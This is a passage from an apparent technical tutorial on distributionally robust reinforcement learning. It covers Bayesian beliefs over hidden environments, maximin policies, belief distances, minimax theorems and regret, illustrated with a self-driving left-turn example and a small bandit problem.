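# Worst-Case Beliefs and Mixture Weights in Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning

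## Background: acting without knowing the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Often the agent does not know which of several environments it is in and has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each one. Because these probabilities may be wrong, distributionally robust methods look for the behaviour that does best against an imagined adversary who can change them within fixed limits.

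A self-driving car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. The oncoming driver may be cautious and give way, or aggressive and keep coming. The car's sensors measure positions and speeds, but not temperament. Turning in front of an aggressive driver causes a crash, while waiting for an empty road delays the car and everyone behind it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* that robust training may lead a car like this to treat every human driver as aggressive, whatever that driver has just done, and so to block traffic.

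### Markov decision processes

The standard model of decisions made over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. Many versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the car, the state is the position and speed of both vehicles.

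A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or probabilities over actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, and the value function is the return to expect from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and rewards, it can compute the best policy. Value iteration starts from any guess at the action values and repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof that each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$.

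*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) models a left turn with conservative and aggressive drivers. The reward is +2 for completing the turn and −2 for a collision, plus a small bonus for speed. In a simplified version that keeps the +2 and −2, turning immediately returns 2 against a conservative driver and −2 against an aggressive one. Waiting for a clear road returns 1 in both cases, because the delay reduces the reward.

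### One hidden environment per episode

The cautious driver and the aggressive driver make two environments: two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, study the general case with $M$ environments. Each episode begins with a random draw, in which environment $m$ comes up with probability $w_m$. That environment stays in force until the episode ends, and nobody tells the agent which one it is. The agent wants a policy that achieves

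$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m V_m^{\pi},$$

where $V_m^{\pi}$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in environment $m$. The $w_m$ are mixture weights, and the hidden variable that identifies the environment is the latent context. A good policy usually has to look at the whole history, because what the other car did two seconds ago is evidence about its driver.

This model has many names, including hidden-model, contextual and concurrent MDP. Researchers in formal verification call it a multi-environment MDP. It is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the hidden part of the state may also change during the episode. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, point out that some questions that are undecidable for general POMDPs become decidable when the hidden variable is fixed. Exact planning is still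 PSPACE-hard even when the agent knows every environment in full, and Kwon and colleagues prove that an agent that must learn the environments from experience can need a number of episodes exponential in $M$.

As evidence comes in, the agent updates its belief $b_t$ by Bayes' rule. Each environment's probability is multiplied by the probability it gave to what just happened, and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

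$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,P_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k} b_t(k)\,P_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

If rewards are random too, their probabilities enter the product in the same way.

Suppose the car starts with a prior, the belief before any observation, of 0.2 that the oncoming driver is aggressive. It edges forward a metre and watches. An aggressive driver responds by speeding up 60% of the time, a cautious one 20% of the time. If the oncoming car speeds up, the probability of an aggressive driver rises to

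$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.2}=\frac{0.12}{0.28}\approx 0.43.$$

If it does not, the probability falls to $0.08/0.72\approx 0.11$. One observation has moved the belief a long way without settling the matter.

Both answers depend on the prior and on the 60% and 20%, and in practice these inputs can be rather arbitrary. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) track whether a driver means to yield, merge aggressively or cruise, starting with equal probabilities. Xu and colleagues also start from a uniform belief. Equal probabilities are a convenient default rather than an estimate from observed drivers.

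### Learning as part of the plan

Before acting, the agent can calculate the probability of each observation and the belief it would then hold. The state and belief together therefore form the state of a larger Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, the averages $\sum_m b(m)P_m(s'\mid s,a)$. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes this construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with the full history in place of the belief. The solution to this MDP is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected return under the given prior, counting the value of what the agent will learn as it acts.

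In the left-turn example, going at once has an expected return of $0.8\times 2+0.2\times(-2)=1.2$, and waiting has a return of 1. A third policy is to edge forward, then turn if the other driver does not speed up and wait otherwise. Edging forward reduces the return by 0.1 because it takes time. Against a cautious driver, this policy has an expected return of $0.8\times 2+0.2\times 1-0.1=1.7$. Against an aggressive driver, it has an expected return of $0.6\times 1+0.4\times(-2)-0.1=-0.3$. Under the prior, its expected return is $0.8\times 1.7+0.2\times(-0.3)=1.3$, the highest of the three. Edging forward adds no reward by itself and is useful only because it improves the decision that follows.

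Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested how much planning with a belief about other drivers helps in a realistic task. They simulated a car that has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre, among drivers who range from timid to aggressive. Their driver models never collide, so they counted hard braking and very slow driving as unsafe. A planner that assumed every driver was normal often reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another planner treated temperament as fresh noise at every step, so it had nothing to learn. It could be very safe, but it never succeeded more than 80% of the time. Compared with these two, a planner that carried a belief about the drivers' temperaments forward into its simulated futures typically halved the rate of unsafe situations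 or raised the success rate by half.

A simpler planner did equally well in many of the tests with less computation. It updated a belief but assumed that all uncertainty would vanish after the next step. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car seldom had to sacrifice reward to gain information in this task. Planning to learn is worth the extra computation when gaining information requires that sacrifice. The computation is considerable, and Guez and colleagues call the exact problem intractable. They approximate it by sampling environments from the current belief and simulating each one.

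### Robust objectives

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal for one prior and carries no promise about any other. The robust Markov decision process deals with a similar worry about transition probabilities. It replaces the single transition model $P$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every model within a chosen distance, the radius, of a nominal model. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst member of the set, and the aim is to make that as high as possible:

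$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;V^{\pi,P}(s).$$

Chen and colleagues trace the framework to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Most algorithms for it need a rectangular set, in which the adversary chooses independently at each state. That fits the left-turn example badly, because a driver's temperament does not change from one moment to the next. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) avoid such robust methods for fixed hidden environments because they consider them unsuitable or too conservative there.

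One can instead leave the environments alone and put the ambiguity set around the belief. With nominal belief $\hat b$, a distance $D$ and radius $\rho$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{b\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_{m} b(m)\,V_m^{\pi},\qquad \mathcal{C}=\{b: D(b,\hat b)\le\rho\}.$$

The policy that solves this problem is called the maximin policy. Bovy and colleagues study the version in which the adversary picks the initial belief from a given set. The belief can also be over groups of environments, as in Xu and colleagues' work.

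The size of $\mathcal{C}$ depends on how much the agent trusts its belief. If $\mathcal{C}$ holds only $\hat b$, the agent trusts its belief fully and the maximin policy is the Bayes-optimal one. If $\mathcal{C}$ holds every possible belief, the agent in effect assumes the worst environment. The expected return is an average over environments, so it can't fall below the lowest return, and the adversary reaches that minimum by putting all the probability on the environment where the policy does worst. A distributionally robust agent falls between these extremes and assumes the worst belief near the nominal one. In the left turn, with an adversary who can move the probability of an aggressive driver by up to 0.1, the returns are as follows.

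| Policy | Cautious driver | Aggressive driver | Trust the belief (0.2) | Worst environment | Worst nearby belief (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at once | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.2 | −2.0 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Edge forward, then decide | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

An agent that trusts its belief about the environment edges forward. An agent that guards against nearby beliefs also edges forward, but the return it can count on is lower. An agent that assumes the worst environment always waits, which blocks the road.

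Bordais and Raskin prove that, for goals that a run either meets or misses, the best guarantee an agent can achieve across all environments equals the value of optimal play under the least favourable prior. In one of their examples, a player must guess which of two card types is more common in a deck, and may first draw as often as she likes. She can make her chance of winning as close to certain as she wants whichever deck she faces, so the worst-case and Bayesian values agree under every prior. A driver at an intersection cannot gather information so freely, because each observation takes time and a crash ends the learning.

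*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) compares controllers that are uncertain about another driver, across 2,880 simulated runs of lane merges and intersections. A controller that treated its average estimate of the other driver as correct took 5.0 seconds on average and collided in 5.6% of runs. One with a fixed safety margin collided in only 0.5% but took 7.9 seconds. The paper's full method, which probes and relaxes its margin as it becomes more certain, collided in 0.9% and took 5.6 seconds. None of the three solves a maximin problem over beliefs, so the parallel with distributionally robust methods is loose, but the fixed-margin result shows how much caution can slow a controller when learning cannot reduce that caution.

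### Measuring the distance between beliefs

A radius means nothing without a distance, and three are common. The total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(b,\hat b)=\max_{A}\,|b(A)-\hat b(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_m|b(m)-\hat b(m)|.$$

Moving the probability of an aggressive driver from 0.2 to 0.3 is a shift of 0.1 in total variation. Xu and colleagues write their "total variance distance" as the largest difference in probability at any single outcome. With two or three environments, this equals the total variation distance. With four, taking 0.1 from each of two environments and adding 0.1 to each of the others counts as 0.1 under their formula but 0.2 in total variation, so their radius can allow a larger shift than the same radius in total variation.

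The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, under $b$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)=\sum_m b(m)\log\frac{b(m)}{\hat b(m)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $b$ gives any probability to an environment that $\hat b$ rules out. An adversary with a finite Kullback–Leibler radius therefore can't give probability to such an environment, whereas one with a total variation radius can. The shift from 0.2 to 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.028. Since $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, a small divergence guarantees a small total variation.

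The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, when moving a unit from environment $i$ to environment $j$ costs $d(i,j)$:

$$W(b,\hat b)=\min_{\kappa}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(i,j)\,d(i,j).$$

Here $\kappa(i,j)\ge 0$ is the amount of probability moved from $i$ to $j$, with $\sum_j\kappa(i,j)=\hat b(i)$ and $\sum_i\kappa(i,j)=b(j)$. Suppose timid, normal and aggressive drivers are at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale, and $d$ is the gap between them. Moving 0.1 of probability from timid to normal gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and moving it from timid to aggressive gives 0.2, although the total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar the environments are, but someone has to choose $d$.

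### Two ways for a belief to be wrong

A policy can perform poorly because its belief doesn't match the world, even when it receives exactly the belief that the model implies. Suppose the car's prior probability that a driver is aggressive is 0.2, but 40% of the drivers at this intersection are aggressive. The car still edges forward and responds to each observation as before. Only the frequency of the environments has changed, but the car's expected return drops from 1.3 to $0.6\times 1.7+0.4\times(-0.3)=0.9$, which is less than it would get by waiting.

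The policy may also receive a corrupted belief even when the model describes the world correctly. Suppose 20% of drivers are aggressive, as the model assumes, but after the oncoming car speeds up, a faulty inference module reports a 0.11 probability that its driver is aggressive, where Bayes' rule gives 0.43. The policy then turns regardless of what it observes. Its expected return falls to $0.8\times 1.9+0.2\times(-2.1)=1.1$ because it acts differently while facing the same mix of drivers.

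A policy can be robust to one of these errors but not the other. A policy that always turns at once ignores its belief, so corrupting the belief cannot hurt it, but it is very vulnerable if aggressive drivers turn out to be common. The two errors can also occur together. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested planners that assumed the wrong correlation between drivers' traits, which misdescribes the population and also distorts the beliefs computed from that description. The planners' performance declined but did not collapse.

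Xu and colleagues switch between the two errors within one paper. The causes they list (too few interactions, a poor inference model and deliberate tampering) all corrupt the belief the policy receives. In their formal objective, however, the policy receives the nominal belief, and the adversary changes the probabilities that weight the outcomes. Their training algorithms perturb the beliefs stored in the agent's data, which is closer to corrupting the policy's input. A theorem about the formal objective does not by itself show that a policy will withstand a faulty belief estimate.

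## How a shifted belief changes values and the best action

When the adversary changes only the weights on the environments, a policy's expected return $V^{\pi}(b)=\sum_m b(m)\,V_m^{\pi}$ is linear in the belief $b$, because the returns $V_m^{\pi}$ stay the same. With two environments, the graph of $V^{\pi}$ is a straight line from the return in one to the return in the other. If the line is steep, a small shift in the belief changes the policy's expected return a lot.

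### Lines and their upper envelope

In the left-turn example, let $p$ be the probability that the oncoming driver is aggressive. Turning at once returns $2-4p$, edging forward returns $1.7-2p$, and waiting returns 1. Turning at once is best when $p$ is below 0.15, edging forward is best between 0.15 and 0.35, and waiting is best above 0.35.

Edging forward gives a straight line even though the car reacts to what it sees, because the rule that turns observations into actions stays the same. The line bends only if the agent recomputes its policy for each prior. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) plot such a case, with an agent that draws an environment at random from its belief and acts as if that one were real. Its curve is quadratic because the belief determines both how often each environment occurs and how often the agent draws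 it.

The best return achievable at each belief is the height of the highest line there:

$$V^{*}(b)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(b).$$

The function $V^{*}$ is the upper envelope of the lines, so it is convex. At the belief halfway between $b$ and $b'$, any policy's return is the average of its returns at $b$ and $b'$, which are at most $V^{*}(b)$ and $V^{*}(b')$. So $V^{*}$ at the midpoint is at most the average of $V^{*}(b)$ and $V^{*}(b')$, and the same argument works for any other weighting. Intuitively, an agent does at least as well on average when it knows which of the two beliefs is right, because it can choose a policy for each instead of using one for both.

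*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) uses convexity to bound the envelope. The return of any single policy is a lower bound, and the average return of an agent that learns the true environment before it acts is an upper bound. For the car at $p=0.2$, the envelope is 1.3 and the upper bound is $0.8\times 2+0.2\times 1=1.8$, so knowing the driver's temperament in advance would raise the average return by 0.5.

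If the episode has a fixed length and there are finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the envelope consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, such as those at 0.15 and 0.35 for the car. Two policies tie at a kink, and the best action changes as the belief passes it. POMDP planners store the envelope as a list of vectors that each hold one policy's returns.

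### A bandit with two environments

Xu and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand, which they use mainly to compare beliefs over single environments with beliefs over groups. It is a bandit, a problem in which the agent's action brings a reward but does not change the state. Action $a_0$ gives a reward of 22 in environment $m_0$ and 0 in $m_1$, while action $a_1$ gives 5 in both.

If $m_0$ has probability $b$, then $a_0$ returns $22b$ and $a_1$ returns 5, so the envelope has one kink, at $b=5/22\approx 0.227$. At the nominal belief of $b=0.4$, well above the kink, $a_0$ returns 8.8.

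The adversary can now move the belief by up to $\rho$ in total variation, which with two environments means changing $b$ by up to $\rho$. It lowers $b$ as far as it can to reduce the value of $a_0$, but it cannot reduce the value of $a_1$.

| Radius | Lowest $b$ allowed | Worst case of $a_0$ | Worst case of $a_1$ | Maximin action | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 5 | $a_0$ | 0 |
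| 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 5 | $a_0$ | 0 |
| 0.173 | 0.227 | 5.0 | 5 | tie | 0 or 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | $a_1$ | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | $a_1$ | 3.8 |

At the radius of 0.2 that Xu and colleagues use, the maximin policy raises the guaranteed return by 0.6, from 4.4 to 5. If the nominal belief is right, the policy lowers the return by $8.8-5=3.8$.

The robust policy loses no nominal value up to a radius of 0.173, where the loss jumps to 3.8 even though the guarantee has hardly improved. Randomising doesn't make this change gradual. At radius 0.2, a policy that plays $a_0$ with probability $q$ has a robust value of $4.4q+5(1-q)=5-0.6q$, which is highest at $q=0$.

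Whether this is a good trade depends on how much weight one gives to beliefs near 0.2. The ambiguity set runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and $a_0$ is the better action on about 93% of that interval. At the lower end it returns 0.6 less than $a_1$, while at the upper end it returns 13.2, which is 8.2 more than $a_1$. The maximin criterion evaluates each policy only at its worst belief, so it ignores the gains elsewhere in the set. That is reasonable if there is no basis for calling one belief in the set more likely than another. An agent that has evidence about which beliefs are more likely, such as a record of past episodes, discards it by using the criterion.

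### When the best action changes

In the bandit, the adversary lowers the return of one action and does not affect the other. More generally, suppose $\pi$ is the best policy under the nominal belief $\hat b$ and $\sigma$ is an alternative. The robust value of $\sigma$ is higher than that of $\pi$ only if the adversary can reduce the return of $\pi$ by more than that of $\sigma$, and the difference exceeds the lead of $\pi$ under $\hat b$.

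With total variation this gives a simple threshold. The adversary does most damage by moving probability $\rho$ from the policy's best environment to its worst, which costs $\rho$ times the gap between the two returns. Call that gap the policy's spread. As long as each policy's best environment has at least probability $\rho$ to begin with, $\sigma$ overtakes $\pi$ when

$$\rho>\frac{V^{\pi}(\hat b)-V^{\sigma}(\hat b)}{\text{spread}(\pi)-\text{spread}(\sigma)},$$

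provided $\pi$ has the larger spread. If it doesn't, $\sigma$ never overtakes within this range. In the bandit the threshold is $3.8/22\approx 0.173$. For the car, edging forward leads waiting by 0.3 at the nominal belief of 0.2 and has a spread of 2, against zero for waiting, so the car switches to waiting at a radius of 0.15.

There is also an exact test for whether a policy is maximin, and it needs no comparison with each rival in turn. Find the belief $b_\pi$ in the ambiguity set at which $\pi$ does worst. If $\pi$ is still the best policy at $b_\pi$, then it is maximin, because for any other policy $\sigma$

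$$\min_{b\in\mathcal C}V^{\sigma}(b)\;\le\;V^{\sigma}(b_\pi)\;\le\;V^{\pi}(b_\pi)\;=\;\min_{b\in\mathcal C}V^{\pi}(b).$$

The converse, that a maximin policy is always best at one of its own worst beliefs, also holds when the minimax theorem below applies. So the nominal policy stops being maximin only if the adversary can push the belief across a kink in the direction that hurts the policy. For example, at radius 0.1 the car's ambiguity set runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and includes the kink at 0.15, below which turning at once is best. But making aggressive drivers more common hurts an edging car, so the adversary moves the belief to 0.3, away from that kink.

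The direction of the adversary's shift depends on how good each environment is overall, as well as on the choice between actions. Suppose both actions in the bandit give 30 more reward in $m_1$. The difference between their rewards in each environment is unchanged, so the kink stays at 0.227. But $m_0$ is now the worse environment for both actions, so the adversary makes it more likely instead of less. At radius 0.2, $a_0$ has a robust value of 25.2 and $a_1$ has 17, so the maximin action switches back to $a_0$.

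Bovy and colleagues warn of a related problem when several experts each supply an environment. Unless the experts calibrate their rewards to a common scale, the robust policy may be biased towards one expert's environment only because of the scale of its rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that an adversary free to choose any prior could choose one under which all rewards are zero. They therefore work mainly with regret, which compares the policy with the best one for each environment.

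### The minimax theorem for beliefs

So far the agent has chosen a policy first and the adversary has responded with a belief. One can also reverse the order, so that the adversary commits to a belief and the agent responds with the best policy for it. Moving second can't hurt the agent, so its value in the reversed game is at least as high. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it is exactly the same when there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the rewards are known and the episode has a fixed length:

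$$\max_{\pi}\min_{b\in\mathcal C}V^{\pi}(b)\;=\;\min_{b\in\mathcal C}\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}(b)\;=\;\min_{b\in\mathcal C}V^{*}(b).$$

The proof rewrites the problem as a matrix game. A randomised policy is equivalent to a probability distribution over the finitely many deterministic policies. The expected return is therefore a sum over all pairs of an environment and a deterministic policy. Each term is the return for that pair, multiplied by the adversary's probability for the environment and the agent's probability for the policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games of this form. The argument also holds for any closed and convex ambiguity set, including one bounded by total variation.

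The right-hand side is the lowest value that the convex envelope takes on the ambiguity set, which is the best guarantee available to the agent. In the original bandit at radius 0.2, the envelope reaches its minimum of 5 on the flat stretch between 0.2 and 0.227, where $a_1$ alone is best.

The lowest point may instead be a kink where a falling line meets a rising one. For example, the original bandit could have a third action $a_2$, with a reward of 0 in $m_0$ and 11 in $m_1$. Its return is $11(1-b)$, which crosses the line of $a_0$ at $b=1/3$, where both return 7.33. At radius 0.2, an agent that always plays $a_0$ has a worst case of 4.4, at $b=0.2$, and one that always plays $a_2$ has the same worst case, at $b=0.6$. An agent that plays $a_0$ with probability one third and $a_2$ with probability two thirds has an expected return of 7.33 in either environment. The two slopes cancel, so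 the adversary cannot lower this return by changing $b$.

The safe action $a_1$ has the best guarantee of any single action, but the mixture does better in both environments. The mixture also lowers the price of robustness from 3.8 to 1.47. However, the agent incurs it at a smaller radius. The mixture becomes the maximin policy once the radius passes 0.067, where the ambiguity set extends beyond the kink at one third, whereas an agent restricted to single actions would keep playing $a_0$ until the radius reached 0.173.

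An agent responding to one known belief never needs to randomise. Under that belief, a mixture's return is the average of the returns of the policies in it, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Randomising helps only when the agent must do well under several beliefs at once. Finding the worst belief and solving for a Bayes-optimal policy there is therefore not enough to obtain a maximin policy. At $b=1/3$ both $a_0$ and $a_2$ are Bayes-optimal, but either one alone guarantees only 4.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that although the value at the worst belief equals the value of the game, a best response to that belief may be a poor maximin policy.

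The guarantee from a mixture is also an average over the agent's random draws. If the environment is $m_1$, the agent still plays $a_0$ a third of the time and gets nothing. The adversary may know the probabilities but must fix the environment without seeing the draw, an assumption that suits a hidden environment that does not react to the agent. The guarantee is less useful in a task that happens only once, because the agent makes only one draw and the average may not be the right quantity to guarantee.

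### Finding the worst belief and the mixture

Bovy and colleagues compute both sides of the game by linear programming. Let $\Gamma$ be the list of return vectors, with $\alpha(m)$ the return of policy $\alpha$ in environment $m$. When the adversary may choose any belief, the worst one solves

$$\min_{b,\,v}\;v\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_m b(m)\,\alpha(m)\le v\;\;\text{for every }\alpha\in\Gamma,$$

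where $b$ is a probability distribution. The agent's mixture $y$ solves the dual problem:

$$\max_{y,\,v}\;v\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{\alpha}y(\alpha)\,\alpha(m)\ge v\;\;\text{for every environment }m.$$

For the bandit with three actions, the first program gives $b=1/3$ and the second gives weights of $1/3$ on $a_0$ and $2/3$ on $a_2$. Both give $v=7.33$. A limit on total variation adds only linear constraints on $b$, so the problem remains a linear program.

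The difficulty is the number of deterministic policies a mixture may include. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, note that a policy over $k$ steps may mix up to $|A|^{|O|^k}$ of them, where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. With two actions, two observations and five steps, that is more than four billion. But Brice and colleagues also prove that if some policy guarantees a given return in each of $n$ environments, then a mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies does too.

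The reason is again geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point in $n$-dimensional space whose coordinates are the policy's returns in the $n$ environments, and mixing policies means averaging their points. Carathéodory's theorem shows that any such average needs at most $n+1$ of the original points, and Brice and colleagues reduce the number needed to $n$. They conclude that finding the best guarantee over a fixed horizon is PSPACE-complete, as is planning in a single known POMDP.

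Androulakis and Dimitrakakis instead have the agent keep a weight on each policy and improve this mixture over many rounds. In each round the adversary picks the worst prior for the current mixture, and the agent then increases the weight of each policy in proportion to how well it does under that prior. With $N$ policies, returns between −1 and 1 and exact values, the total shortfall against the best fixed mixture after $K$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{K\ln N}$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The agent must evaluate every policy in every round, and Androulakis and Dimitrakakis concede that they have no useful procedure for large problems.

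An agent that remembers its history can carry out a mixture by drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it throughout, or equivalently by randomising at each step with probabilities that depend on what has happened so far. An agent without memory generally can't carry out the mixture, because it forgets which policy it drew. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) studies policies that see only the latest observation and the time. For a single POMDP, deciding whether such a policy can reach a given return is NP-complete. With several environments and a worst-case objective, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as the NP-complete ones and probably harder.

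### An adversary with no limits

If the adversary may choose any belief at all, the robust value of a policy is its return in its worst environment, and the theorem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\min_m V_m^{\pi}\;=\;\min_{b}V^{*}(b),$$

with the minimum on the right taken over all beliefs. The left-hand side contains no probabilities over environments, so planning for the worst environment and planning for the worst prior give the same value.

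Bordais and Raskin prove the same equality for runs that never end. Each state has a number, and a run succeeds if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even. This condition can express goals such as reaching a target or returning to it infinitely often. Because there are infinitely many policies for endless runs, and an optimal one may not exist, they replace the maximum over policies with a supremum and the minimum over beliefs with an infimum.

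To prove this, they first let the agent draw a strategy at random and exchange the order of play using a generalisation of von Neumann's theorem that requires only the number of environments to be finite. They then show that the initial draw is unnecessary, because for every mixture there is a single strategy, randomising as it goes, that matches the mixture's probability of success in each environment.

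A harder version of their card game, in which the player sees only one card before she guesses, shows what the result does and doesn't imply. Two thirds of the deck is of one type, so guessing the type of the card she sees succeeds with probability 2/3 in both environments. Always guessing type 1 succeeds with probability $b$, the prior probability that type 1 is in the majority, and always guessing type 2 succeeds with probability $1-b$. The envelope is therefore

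$$V^{*}(b)=\max\{b,\;1-b,\;2/3\}.$$

Its lowest value is 2/3, at every prior between 1/3 and 2/3. This is also the best guarantee across the two environments, as the theorem implies.

Neither deck is worse than the other, because a player who knew which one she faced would win for certain. The least favourable priors are the ones that leave her unsure, and a player who assumed that type 1 was in the majority would lose every time she was wrong. In the left-turn problem, by contrast, the envelope reaches its minimum of 1 at every belief from 0.35 up to certainty that the driver is aggressive, so a car that assumes an aggressive driver and waits happens to have the maximin policy. The over-cautious cars that Xu and colleagues warn about come from problems like this one, where one environment is bad for the agent even when the agent knows it is in that environment.

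Bordais and Raskin also show how quickly the envelope can change. If every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, as a probability of success does, then

$$|V^{*}(b)-V^{*}(b')|\le \mathrm{TV}(b,b').$$

When returns lie between 0 and 1, the value is 1-Lipschitz in total variation. If the belief moves from $b'$ to $b$ while the policy stays fixed, the expected return can rise only through the environments that gain probability. Those gains sum to the total variation distance, and each is multiplied by a return of at most 1, so the expected return rises by at most that distance. This holds for every policy, so it also holds for the best achievable return, and the same argument with $b$ and $b'$ swapped bounds the decrease. The card game reaches the bound, since its value rises by exactly 0.1 between $b=0.9$ and $b=1$. For returns on another scale, the bound is multiplied by the range of possible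 returns. In the original bandit the range is 22, so a shift of 0.2 can change the best achievable return by at most 4.4. The actual change, when $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, is 3.8. The value is therefore continuous in the belief, even where the best action changes abruptly.

This property makes the worst prior easier to find. Bordais and Raskin approximate the value at each point of a fine grid over the space of beliefs and take the lowest. No belief between the grid points can be much worse. Their procedure runs in exponential space, or polynomial space if the input writes its probabilities in unary. Earlier procedures needed doubly exponential space. With two environments, the curve has a single valley, so a search like binary search can find the lowest point with far fewer evaluations.

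The bound is also used to drop environments whose probability has become very small. Removing an environment that has probability $\varepsilon$ under a prior changes the value under that prior by at most $\varepsilon$. However, the policy's return in the dropped environment may be as bad as that environment allows.

Bovy and colleagues tested worst-environment planning on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot looks for good rocks on a grid. The robust policy's guaranteed return was close to what the robot could get if it knew its environment, and far above the worst return from planning for one environment and acting in another. The main drawback of robustness was computing time. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock out of two, finding the robust policy took about twice as long as solving all the environments separately. With one good rock out of four, it took 65 times as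 long.

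## Measuring regret instead of reward

If one environment is bad for every policy, as the one with an aggressive driver is for the car, an adversary minimizing the agent's return can choose that environment. Suppose the bandit from the previous section had a third environment, $m_2$, where both actions give a reward of 0. An adversary free to choose any belief would put all the probability on $m_2$, and every policy would have a robust value of 0. The maximin criterion would then not favor either action, although the choice matters a great deal in $m_0$ and $m_1$.

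Rigter (2022) objects in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that worst-case planning can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. One alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for the environment it is in. Every policy has zero regret in $m_2$, so an adversary trying to raise regret gains nothing by choosing $m_2$.

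### Three kinds of regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish three quantities, which differ in what the agent's competitor knows. The plain regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$ is

$$R_m^{\pi}=V_m^{*}-V_m^{\pi},\qquad V_m^{*}=\max_{\sigma}V_m^{\sigma}.$$

The Bayesian regret is the average of this quantity under a belief $b$, so the competitor is an oracle that knows the environment in every episode:

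$$L^{\pi}(b)=\sum_m b(m)\,R_m^{\pi}.$$

The Bayes-optimal regret compares the policy with a competitor that knows only the belief and plans as well as possible under it:

$$R^{\pi}(b)=V^{*}(b)-V^{\pi}(b).$$

Bayesian regret is at least as large as Bayes-optimal regret, because the oracle knows more. The difference is the value of learning the environment before acting:

$$L^{\pi}(b)=\Big[\sum_m b(m)V_m^{*}-V^{*}(b)\Big]+R^{\pi}(b).$$

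In the earlier intersection example, the car edges forward because its prior puts the share of aggressive drivers at 20%, when the true share is 40%. Its expected return is 0.9. An oracle that knows each driver's temperament would average $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 1=1.6$, so the Bayesian regret is 0.7. The best policy for a 40% share is to wait, which returns 1, so the Bayes-optimal regret is 0.1. Correcting the prior would recover only that 0.1, because the other 0.6 comes from not knowing each driver's temperament.

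The price of robustness is also a Bayes-optimal regret, that of the maximin policy at the nominal belief. Under a fixed belief, measuring regret instead of reward doesn't change the agent's choice, because the competitor's return doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The policy with the lowest regret is therefore also the one with the highest expected return. Regret changes the agent's behaviour only when an adversary chooses the belief.

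### Which of the games have a value

If the agent commits to its policy first and the adversary may choose any belief, the three kinds of regret give the same answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that

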